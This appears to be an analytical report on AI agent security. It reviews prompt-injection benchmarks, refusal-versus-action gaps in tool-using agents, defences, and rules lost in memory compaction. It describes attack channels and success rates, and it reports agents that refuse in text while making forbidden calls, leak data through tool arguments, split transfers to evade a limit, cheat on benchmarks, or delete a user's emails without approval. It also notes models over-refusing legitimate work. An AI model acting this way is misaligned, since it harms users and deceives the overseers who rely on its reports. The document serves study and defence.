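Adding the relevant safety rules to each agent's system instructions in the food-delivery tasks reduced the success rate of attacks through the environment from 11.1% to 4.4%, and of attacks through the user's request from 20.3% to 4.6%. Attacks through tool results still succeeded 45.3% of the time. Letting the model reason before acting wasn't a dependable defence either. It made all four models that could run with or without reasoning more vulnerable to altered system instructions, by up to 42 percentage points for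 Qwen-Plus, but made Haiku 4.5 less vulnerable to a false history, by 8 points in each area. Reasoning can expose an inconsistency, but it can also produce a justification for following the planted text.

### CLAWSAFETY: one model in three harnesses

All the Risky-Bench agents ran in the same kind of simulation, but *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also varied the harness. Its 120 test cases put an agent in a realistic office workspace in one of five fields, such as finance or law. The software engineering workspace has 25 Python files, a database with eight tables, Slack exports, email archives and monitoring data. Each case is a 64-turn conversation with a user who means no harm. The agent spends 45 turns on ordinary work before it comes across hostile text in a skill file, an email or a web page. In the last 16 turns, the user asks for documents such as reports and email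 drafts. An attack counts as successful only if the agent fully completes the harmful action.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in three harnesses. Nanobot is a lightweight alternative to OpenClaw, and NemoClaw is Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with added restrictions on network and file access. The attack success rates were:

| Harness | Skill files | Email | Web pages | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
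| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the model and harness together. This is plausible, and ClawsBench found larger differences between harnesses, but this table is weak evidence for it. The OpenClaw figures fit 40 cases per channel, while some of the NemoClaw and Nanobot figures can't come from 40 cases and fit 24. If those two harnesses faced 24 cases per channel, or 72 in total, the 8.6-point gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot has a standard error of about 7 points. That gap could easily be chance, and so could the finding that email overtook skill files on Nanobot. The choice of model mattered more, with overall rates on OpenClaw ranging from 40.0% for Sonnet to 75.0% for GPT-5.1.

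NemoClaw's restrictions didn't produce a lower attack success rate. One likely reason is that blocking network connections doesn't stop a secret or a false figure from appearing in a document the user asked for, which is enough for many attacks to count as successful.

Attacks succeeded more often in longer conversations. In a sample of eight finance cases, the success rate against Sonnet rose from 50.0% with 10 turns to 77.5% with 64, and the rate against GPT-5.1 rose from 75.0% to 95.0%. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the context that builds up over a long session, which they say makes planted instructions look like normal work. Longer conversations may also include more requests for documents in which a leak can occur, giving attacks more chances to succeed. In either case, a test with short prompts would have given lower figures.

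Sonnet never forwarded login credentials or took a destructive action in any of the OpenClaw cases, so its 40% overall rate covers less drastic harms. It was better at detecting planted commands than planted claims. The researchers compared three fake alerts that looked the same and appeared in the same kind of web page. Two told the agent to update a record, and Sonnet refused both times, although once it repeated the planted value in its warning. The third stated that two records didn't match, and Sonnet put the false finding in a report to a vice president. These are only three cases, but they suggest that a defence that looks for instructions can miss false claims. An invoice agent, for example, can lose money because of a false statement about a bank account, even if nobody gives it an instruction.

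The researchers refined their attacks against leading models until the attacks worked well. The success rates therefore apply to a skilled and persistent attacker, and ordinary junk mail would succeed much less often.

### Injection results in system cards

AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. TechRepublic reports that in an August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company built it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests.

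GPT-6 Sol, which followed in October, failed against 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones, according to the scores in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German IT company ctsd, gives that model a failure rate of 8.5% on indirect attacks, against 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. Yet OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate was 3.77%. The figures probably conflict because they come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

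The rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks them down by number of attempts, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

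Anthropic also tested later models on coding. With 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). The defence is very strong if 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, but if it is the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 independent tries would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

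### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

That last figure comes from 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula that gives the chance of solving a problem in several tries. Here p is the chance that a single hostile item succeeds and n is the number of such items, and the formula again assumes independent outcomes. An agent that resists 99.9% of hostile items (p = 0.1%) has about a 63% chance of failing at least once when it meets 1,000 of them.

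An injection success rate that looks negligible for one reply can matter for an agent that runs all year. The inbox agent processes about 800 emails a month. If 1% of them contained an injection, it would receive 96 hostile emails a year. If each had a 2.87% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 21% in a month and 94% in a year. If that chance were 0.1% per email, the yearly figure would be 9%. The 1% is only an assumption, and 2.87% is probably too high for the average hostile email because OpenAI's tests use deliberately strong attacks.

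The outcomes of repeated attempts often aren't independent, as the Opus 4.6 results show. With p = 17.8%, the formula predicts a 98% chance of success within 20 attempts and near certainty within 200, but the measured figure at 200 was 78.6%. Some scenarios are probably easy to attack, while others resist nearly every attempt. In an extreme case, attacks might always succeed in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate would then be 20% whether the attacker made one attempt or 200. When p varies between scenarios like this, using its average in the formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts.

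The formula can underestimate an attacker's chance of success if the attacker learns from failures, because later attempts have a better chance than the first. Success is also correlated between agents. If thousands of companies run the same model in the same harness, an email that works on one will probably work on many. The expected number of successful attacks is still np, but the successes are more likely to come all at once.

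### Training models to rank instructions

One defence is to train the model to give some sources priority over others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's order of priority, called the instruction hierarchy: system, then developer, then user, then tool. They define it as follows. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from the ith role, starting with the highest. Then

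Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. If the packaging company's instructions forbid payments to accounts that aren't on file, the agent should ignore an email that asks for such a payment. But if the company never wrote that rule, the email doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, and this definition gives the agent no reason to reject it. The ranking doesn't cover false statements of fact, because they aren't instructions.

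To train the behaviour, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini simple high-priority rules, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote lower-priority messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break those rules. It could test each message and revise it based on the result before the final version went into training. A short Python program checked whether the response followed the rule, which left less room for disputed grades. Some tasks included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so a model that refused everything would score badly.

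The training raised average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model's responses from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%. The gains are substantial, but an 11.8% failure rate against adaptive attacks is still high for an agent that strangers can contact as often as they like.

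### Filters and separation

An input filter scans incoming text, often with a second model, and blocks or flags suspicious items before they reach the agent. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine emails would hold up about eight of the company's messages a month, which may be acceptable. Attacks that read like normal business are harder to catch. Suppliers sometimes change their bank details, and the wording of an email may not reveal whether the change is real. Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI now compares injection to the social engineering that criminals use on employees, and has acknowledged that sophisticated attempts succeed about half the time before they trigger countermeasures.

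A developer can also assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage they can do. An attacker can steal information through an agent only if the agent can access private data, read untrusted content and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an indirect injection could extract data without any action by the user.

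The packaging company could split its agent so that one model call, with no tools and no access to other records, reads the email and returns only an invoice number, an amount and a due date. Ordinary code would compare these with the order, and the payment tool would pay only the account already on file. An injection could still make the model return a wrong number, but it couldn't send the payment to a different account.

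The separation makes the agent somewhat less useful. The company would need a person to approve each new supplier's account, and the agent couldn't act on an unusual but legitimate request that doesn't fit the three fields. Shapira and colleagues describe the same trade-off for web agents. An agent that runs as an extension in the user's browser can use every site where the user is logged in, and so can an attacker who takes control of it. An agent that runs in an isolated remote browser starts without those logins or the user's files, so it can do less harm, but it loses part of that protection once the user gives it a password for a task.

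## Outputs that become actions: refusing in words and acting through tools

A hostile email can cause a payment only if the model outputs a tool call and the harness executes it. Several experiments since 2024 have found that a model may refuse a request in a chat but carry out a similar one when it has tools. Sometimes it apologises and carries out the request in the same run.

### From tokens to a payment

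A tool call consists of tokens like any other output. The tool descriptions in the model's input give each tool's name, purpose and parameters, and the model can then write a call in an agreed format, such as:

```
{"tool": "pay_invoice", "supplier": "1207", "amount": 4180, "currency": "EUR"}
```

When the harness finds text in this format, it reads the name and the parameters, checks the permission settings and runs the matching function, which in this case sends an order to the bank. It treats the rest of the output as ordinary text. In a chat without tools, the same line would be a suggestion that an employee could ignore. The model generates the tokens the same way in both cases, and only the code that reads them is different.

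Even a small formatting error can stop a tool call from doing anything, so a model that often makes such errors can look safer than it is. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 models as agents and found that they often got the syntax wrong. The researchers had to add special instructions on how to write a call.

### Speech, attempt and effect

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) separates what an agent writes from what it tries to do and what happens as a result. Suppose the packaging company forbids payments to accounts that aren't on file, and an invoice asks for one. The agent's speech is its text, such as "I can't pay this account". An attempt is a tool call for the forbidden payment, and the effect is money leaving the company's account. If the payment tool rejects unknown accounts,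 an attempt has no effect. A refusal in the text doesn't stop the call, because the harness executes it regardless of the text around it.

A test of a bare model can score only the text the model writes. Most of the agent tests below score attempted actions, since their tools are simulated and no real money or data is at stake.

### BrowserART and AgentHarm

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents, each paired with a chat request. The chat version might ask for an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser version names a recipient and asks the agent to send the email. Most of the browser tasks use imitation websites. Without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training), GPT-4o complied with 12% of the chat requests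 but attempted 74% of the browser tasks.

GPT-4o was the extreme case. GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67% of the browser tasks, and the other six models attempted between 10% and 25%. The tendency to refuse fell least in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. After the researchers rewrote the tasks that the agents had refused, the total share of tasks attempted rose to 98% for GPT-4o and 63% for o1-preview.

Agents read much more text than chatbots do, so Kumar and colleagues checked whether length alone made models comply more often as agents. They put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request. Only Gemini 1.5 complied more often, so length can't explain most of the difference between chat and agent behavior.

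Some of the logs contain a refusal followed by an action. When GPT-4o was asked to research how to smuggle cash out of the United States, it wrote twice that it couldn't assist and then moved to click the search button. Kumar and colleagues suggest that refusal training may have rewarded the apology without teaching the model to stop. GPT-4o also classified the outputs as harmful or harmless. It mislabeled some of each, but the researchers think these errors weren't enough to change the main result.

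AgentHarm relies less on a model's judgement. It has 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, and variants bring the total to 440. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. A program checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and emailed the right address. A model judges only whether the email really orders the passport. The email's content has to be checked because a tool call isn't always compliance. For example, when a task asked for a tweet encouraging self-harm, GPT-4o might post one discouraging it.

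Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o refused 49% of the tasks, Mistral Large 2 refused 1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%. Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some tasks as chat requests that needed no tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these, compared with 50.0% of the agent tasks. The three Claude models in this comparison each refused about 7 percentage points more often in chat. The percentages in the comparison are all multiples of 1/44, which suggests a sample of 44 tasks and a difference of three tasks for each Claude model.

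Two settings that a harness developer controls also changed the results. Forcing the model to output a tool call, which some APIs allow, lowered Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate from 84% to 63%. Adding an instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 49% to 83%.

### Newer models

Refusal rates on such tests are now often high but vary a lot. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025), the model complied with 14% of AgentHarm tasks when it reasoned first and 4% when it didn't. On xAI's own chat test, the figures were 7% and 5%. The two tests contain different requests, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of tools. xAI still used AgentHarm in its *Grok 4.20 model card* (April 2026).

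*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested 11 models on the same harmful requests with and without tools. Each request came with an image, and the tools could zoom in, label objects, read text or run code. With tools, every model's rate of failing to refuse went up, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. These increases are far smaller than GPT-4o's on BrowserART. They also reflect what the models said, not what they did, because the researchers scored the final answer and none of the tools could do much harm.

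When the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, failures remained about as common. What the tool returned therefore seems to matter less than whether the model used one. Repeating the original request in the input just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average, which supports the idea that tool results weaken the harmful request's influence on the answer. Failures also became more common as the number of tool calls grew, but this is weaker evidence, since a model that is about to refuse is unlikely to keep calling tools.

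Tests on whole devices give less reassuring results. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) covers nine models that operated phones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of them rarely refused instructions to misuse the phone, and they were more successful at harms that look like ordinary activity, such as online fraud. In *SEAM* (2026), a November test of agents that operate computers, five proprietary configurations carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of cases, and the other models did so in 17.5% to 91.6%. But three of those five had low harm rates partly because they completed fewer tasks of any kind. They completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of matching harmless tasks, while the others completed over 90%.

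Anthropic reports a similar trade-off for Claude Sonnet 5 in its coding agent, Claude Code. The model refuses malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refuses more of the legitimate ones.

### Mind the GAP: refusing and acting in one run

BrowserART and AgentHarm compare separate runs, but in *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for refusals and forbidden tool calls within the same run. They tested six models in February 2026, in settings such as a drug company, a law office and a school. In each setting, the agent had four or five simulated tools and received seven requests for protected data or actions, most of which used jailbreak techniques. The researchers varied the wording of the request and the system instructions, and ran each combination three times. The total was 17,420 runs, including 3,887 controls with legitimate requests.

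For a run x, let F(x) be the set of forbidden tool calls that the model attempted. The main measures are:

- TC-safe(x): F(x) is empty.
- T-safe(x): the final text contains a refusal and no protected personal data.
- GAP(x): T-safe(x) is true and TC-safe(x) is false.
- LEAK(x): TC-safe(x) is false and the text contains protected personal data.

Ordinary code checked whether each call was forbidden, using the tool's name and, in two settings, its parameters too. Pattern matching detected refusals and agreed with a model judge 97.1% of the time. The system instructions were neutral, told the agent to check that each action was authorised, or encouraged it to use tools.

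| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, safety instructions | No forbidden call, tools encouraged | Refusal plus forbidden call, safety instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6% |
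| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4% |

In 219 of roughly 4,500 runs with safety instructions, or about 5%, the model both refused in text and made a forbidden call. Every model had some of these runs. Forbidden calls without a refusal were much more common, but someone who relied on the text to detect trouble could still be badly misled. When the instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 211 of its 266 text refusals came with a forbidden call.

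The scored text comes after the last tool call, so the models may not be refusing and acting "simultaneously", as Cartagena and Teixeira describe. A model may have fetched patient records, recognised the problem and then declined to reveal them. In 167 of the 219 runs, the model made just one forbidden call. Fetching the records still violated the test's rules, and a refusal after a payment would come too late. But the GAP measure can't distinguish a model that reconsiders a request from one that hides what it is doing.

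Text and actions differ more clearly in other examples. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced personal data in its text with "[REDACTED]" while putting the real values into a tool call. In one run, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak, decided to follow security practices, and then tried to read four production passwords and keys. It reasoned that the tools' access controls would determine whether the user had permission. That can be sensible if the controls exist, and in this run they blocked the calls, but nothing would have blocked them in the runs without enforcement.

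Claude's high scores come mostly from runs in which it called no tools, which made up 74% of its runs under neutral instructions. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement. Their conclusion seems too harsh, because the requests were meant to be refused, and an agent that refuses one at once has no reason to call a tool. Claude also made no forbidden calls in its 648 control runs. The explanation fits DeepSeek better. Its score rose when the instructions encouraged tool use because, surprisingly, it made fewer calls of every kind.

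The researchers also ran the agents with software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs that leaked data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The share with a forbidden attempt didn't change detectably, though Cartagena and Teixeira note that their sample was too small to rule out a modest deterrent effect. Their design was also unlikely to detect one, because the model learns about the blocking only when a forbidden call fails, and by then the run already counts as unsafe.

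### A transfer limit and a built-in zero

Yu and colleagues simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums to get around the limit. They sent 250 requests to Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, two open-weight models that were already old when the results appeared in March 2026. Each model received every request without tools, with tools that let forbidden transfers through, and with tools that blocked them.

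With tools, Llama broke the rules in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of requests that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%. Yu and colleagues compare these rates with 0% in the text-only setting and conclude that access to tools causes the failures.

But a model without tools can't make a transfer, so the design guarantees the zero. The only fair comparison is with violations in the text. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but in the results Mistral's text broke the policy in 18% of requests that required arithmetic and 18% of those that described an emergency. With tools, its violation rate in emergencies was still 18%. Llama's results do show a contrast, since its text never broke the policy, but they come from one old model in one simulated bank.

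The comparison of attempts with effects also has problems. For Llama's arithmetic requests, Yu and colleagues report an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%, and attribute the difference to enforcement. But they measured effects where the tools blocked nothing, so enforcement can't have reduced them. Since 41 is exactly half of 82, they may have divided the completed transfers by all the runs, including those in which the tools blocked every forbidden transfer.

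In one of their examples, the agent was asked to transfer $2,000. It announced that it would make two transactions and sent $1,000 twice. Each transfer was within the limit, but making two broke the ban on splitting transfers.

### Keeping the request the same

A better test keeps the request fixed and adds tools in stages. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) did this with AgentHarm tasks and eight open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. In ordinary chat, the models refused between 73% and nearly 100% of the tasks. Telling them they were agents, without giving them tools, made little difference.

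Next, the researchers showed the models the tool descriptions but told them to reply in conversation. Refusal rates fell by 6 to 39 points. When the researchers instructed the models to make a tool call, the rates were 16 to 84 points lower than in chat. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 94% of the tasks to 10%, while Gemma 4 12B still refused 78%. The largest drops partly reflect obedience to an explicit order to use the tool. The drop when models were told to reply in conversation is more informative, because they called tools they had been told not to use.

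The scoring also changed between stages. A judge model assessed the chat replies, but when tools were present, the researchers checked for calls to the relevant functions. A model with tools that gave harmful advice in plain text might therefore have counted as safe. If so, the real drop would be larger.

### Behavior Beyond Text: the refusal signal

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) combines a behavioural test with measurements inside five open-weight models. Half of its 2,304 prompts are harmful. The harmful prompts form 384 groups of three: a chat request, a version with tools, and a version with tools that adds pressure or jailbreak-style wording. The prompts are set in finance, healthcare, education and law.

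Claude Opus 5 judged whether each chat reply was a refusal. For tool calls, the researchers wrote 20 rules in code, one for each tool. A rule might flag a call that requested protected health information or one that had "skip_approval" where an approval number belonged. The harness never executed the calls, so the test measures only attempts.

Let R be the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat, and U the set for which it made an unsafe call with tools. The divergence is

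D = |R ∩ U| / |R|

A model that rarely refuses in chat doesn't get a higher or lower D for that reason alone.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, standard wording | Divergence, pressured wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The 66% is therefore the result for one model under pressure. With standard wording, the figures range from 10% to 52%. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. Command R's figure is low mostly because it rarely used tools. It made a call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

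The three prompts in a group have the same intent but different wording, and the tool versions name particular tools. A model might have accepted some of the requests it refused once in chat if they had been worded differently, but D counts these as an effect of tools. Rodríguez and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the request unchanged, and they still found large drops.

Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause in the numbers that each model computes internally just before its first output token. At a given layer, these numbers form a vector, a. The researchers averaged the vectors for harmful chat requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and scaled the result to length one to get a direction, r. The refusal signal for a prompt is the projection a · r, which measures how far a points along r.

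Adding tools weakened the signal in four of the five models, with Llama the exception. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Given one run with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run has the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

Prediction doesn't establish cause, so the researchers restored the signal during tool runs. They replaced a with

a′ = a + (s − a · r) r

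where s is the signal from the matching chat request. This changes the vector only along r. In four of the models, it stopped between 13% and 34% of the unsafe calls. In Gemma it stopped 90%, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls to begin with. Most of the time the model simply made no call. Only 3% to 9% of the unsafe calls gave way to a safe one, and among the calls the models still made, at least 80% were unsafe.

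Strengthening the signal further had the same drawback. In Qwen, the strongest setting that still gave coherent output reduced unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but it also reduced tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%. A mild setting worked better in Mistral, where unsafe calls fell from 27% to 17% and harmless tool use did not fall.

The signal thus seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. The name "refusal signal" is also doubtful for Qwen and Gemma. Removing the direction should make a model refuse less, but it made both models refuse more. The direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it may mostly reflect how harmful a request is.

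Rodríguez and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in a different way. In the models they studied, information about harm remained easy to read from the internal vectors when tools were present, but the models needed a stronger indication of harm before they refused. An automated attack that searches for disruptive strings of text also overcame refusals with tools more often, and in fewer steps, than refusals in chat.

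### What refusal training leaves out

The usual training methods may explain these findings. People or other models rate a model's text, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Kumar and colleagues point out that the examples of refusals tend to be short and may include few agent tasks. A model can then learn to refuse a harmful question without learning to withhold a harmful tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira propose that the model chooses its words and its tool calls through partly separate internal processes. They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiments can't confirm it because they observed only behaviour.

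The internal measurements support a weaker version of this claim. In all seven models where they could make the comparison, Rodríguez and colleagues found that partly different neurons represent harm in chat and tool requests. Gupta and colleagues found that the harm direction from chat closely matched the one from tool prompts in three models, but not in Command R or Llama. Neither study shows that training caused these patterns, since neither compared models trained with and without examples of harmful tool calls.

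Such training is the obvious remedy. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest rating whole runs and using coded rules like theirs for part of the reward. The reward would also have to cover legitimate work, or a model could score perfectly by never calling a tool, much as some of the agents in *SEAM* kept their harm rates low.

### Instructions and checks on calls

Deployers usually can't retrain the model, but they control its instructions. Telling the agent to check authorisation before each call reduced forbidden calls in all six models in *Mind the GAP*. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, safety instructions cut Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. A warning about the specific danger doesn't always help. In *SEAM*, two models built for computer use still carried out the harmful action in 72% and 51% of cases when the input stated the hazard.

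The harness or the tool can also check each call before executing it, as a payment tool does when it pays only accounts on file. This works even when the model's judgement fails. But checks on single calls miss harm spread over several, as the two $1,000 transfers show. The packaging company's payment tool would therefore need to track the total already paid on each order. It would also need to record rejected attempts so that someone can find out why the agent made them.

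## Memory that carries from one call to the next

A payment tool can limit the total paid on an order only if something records the earlier payments, and the model depends on stored records in the same way. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested how much such records help. Their agents worked through series of four to six sessions in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one session, for example, a customer might agree to a partial refund but tell the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session the agent had to refund the right amount, and a program had checked that the later session's input didn't reveal it. Without memory, GPT-4.1 mini completed none of these tasks. With memory, it completed at least 55% of those that depended on a single fact, and sometimes all of them. The agent was bound to fail without memory because the tasks were designed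 to require information from earlier sessions, but a lot of office work has the same structure.

Stored text also becomes part of later inputs, so one mistake can affect every call that reads it. How that happens depends on the form of memory:

| Form | Who writes it | Who reads it | What gets lost | How an error persists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing transcript | The harness adds every message, action and result | The model, in full, at every call | Nothing, until the context window is full | An outdated statement stays in the input next to the newer one |
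| Compaction summary | Usually the same model, when the harness asks for it | The model, in place of the older history | Whatever the summary omits | The model writes each later summary from the faulty one |
| Notes file | The model, using a file tool | The model, in later sessions | Often the circumstances behind a note | The harness keeps loading the note until someone changes it |
| Searchable store | A program or model that extracts facts from each session | The model, but only the records that a search returns | Records the search misses | Old and new versions of a fact come back together |
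| Shared file | Several agents or people | All of them | Often who wrote an entry, and for which task | One agent's error reaches the others |

### The growing transcript

A complete transcript can still mislead the model. Suppose the inbox agent writes "invoice 32 is unpaid", and an employee then pays the invoice. The transcript now contains both the agent's statement and the bank's notice of payment, and the model has to act on the newer one.

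*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested how an agent's earlier statements affect its later actions, using files that could be locked or unlocked. In each history, the agent correctly described a file's state in an earlier reply, and then an event changed that state. The file became locked in 75 histories and unlocked in another 75. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, keeping the earlier statements in the input raised the number of unsafe moves from 10 to 31. Letting the model reason before it acted made its actions respond more to the new event.

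### Compaction

Most harnesses compact a transcript when it fills around 90–95% of the context window. They have the model summarise its work so far, then start a new context with the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. The new context therefore keeps any rule in the standing instructions, but it keeps a rule that a user typed during the conversation only if the summary repeats it.

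In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked whether summaries kept three such rules during ProgramBench, a test in which an agent rebuilds a program from a copy that it can run but not read. The rules forbid copying the original, using the internet, and submitting code that wraps or derives from the original. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the harness's instructions explicitly called for any constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The averages for later summaries probably come mostly from the GPT models, which compacted often and dropped more rules, so the rise may overstate how quickly a single model loses them.

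The lost rules had little visible effect on scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues point out that in these benchmarks the agent's code stays on disk, where the agent can reread it, while the rules exist only in the context. Losing the rules didn't explain why agents started to cheat, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

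Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary favours information needed to continue the task, and prohibitions aren't needed for that.

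Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses in *Lost in Context Compaction*, where summaries and other shortened histories kept an average of only 17% of the rules. Most of the models were small or open-weight, and the researchers stated each rule once, at the top of about 100,000 tokens of other material. On one set of agent sessions, retention reached about 90% when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. Rules stated near the end also usually survived more often. Retention in these tests depended heavily on the model, the length of the history and where the rule appeared, so the 17% isn't an estimate for current commercial products.

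*Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack in which hostile material causes the summary to omit a legitimate rule. A filter that checks the summary for malicious instructions would find none. The study distinguishes this deletion from cases where the model overlooks a rule that is still in a long context.

### How "ask before paying" disappears

Suppose the packaging company's bookkeeper starts a long session by writing, "Clear the March invoices. Ask me before paying anything." The payment tool is still set to "always allow", so only this message makes the agent wait.

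1. The agent works through 31 of the 40 invoices. Each time, it checks the order, asks the bookkeeper, gets a yes and pays.
2. The history reaches the harness's limit, and the harness asks for a summary. The model writes:

```
Task: clear the March invoices. 31 of 40 paid.
Next: invoice 32, supplier 1207, EUR 4,180. Order price EUR 3,800.
Supplier says cardboard costs have gone up.
Bank account matches the one on file.
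```

3. The harness removes the old messages. The new context contains the company's standing instructions, this summary and the word "continue".
4. The model outputs a payment of €4,180. The harness finds that payments are allowed and sends the order to the bank.

Everything in the summary is true and it covers what the agent needs to finish the job, but it omits the bookkeeper's rule. The model in step 4 no longer has the rule in its input, so it isn't overriding her. The next summary will start from this one, so the rule won't come back unless she repeats it.

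Something similar seems to have happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. Yue's OpenClaw agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue then connected it to a larger, real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. In a post of 23 February, reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, Yue described running to the computer because commands from a phone didn't stop the agent. Yue said the agent had lost the instruction during compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*.

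Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) in which the summary kept it. These figures make Yue's explanation plausible, though they can't confirm what happened in that inbox.

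Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Deletions may have continued in some sessions because the summary could also change the task itself. In one session, the summary had turned a request to suggest deletions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

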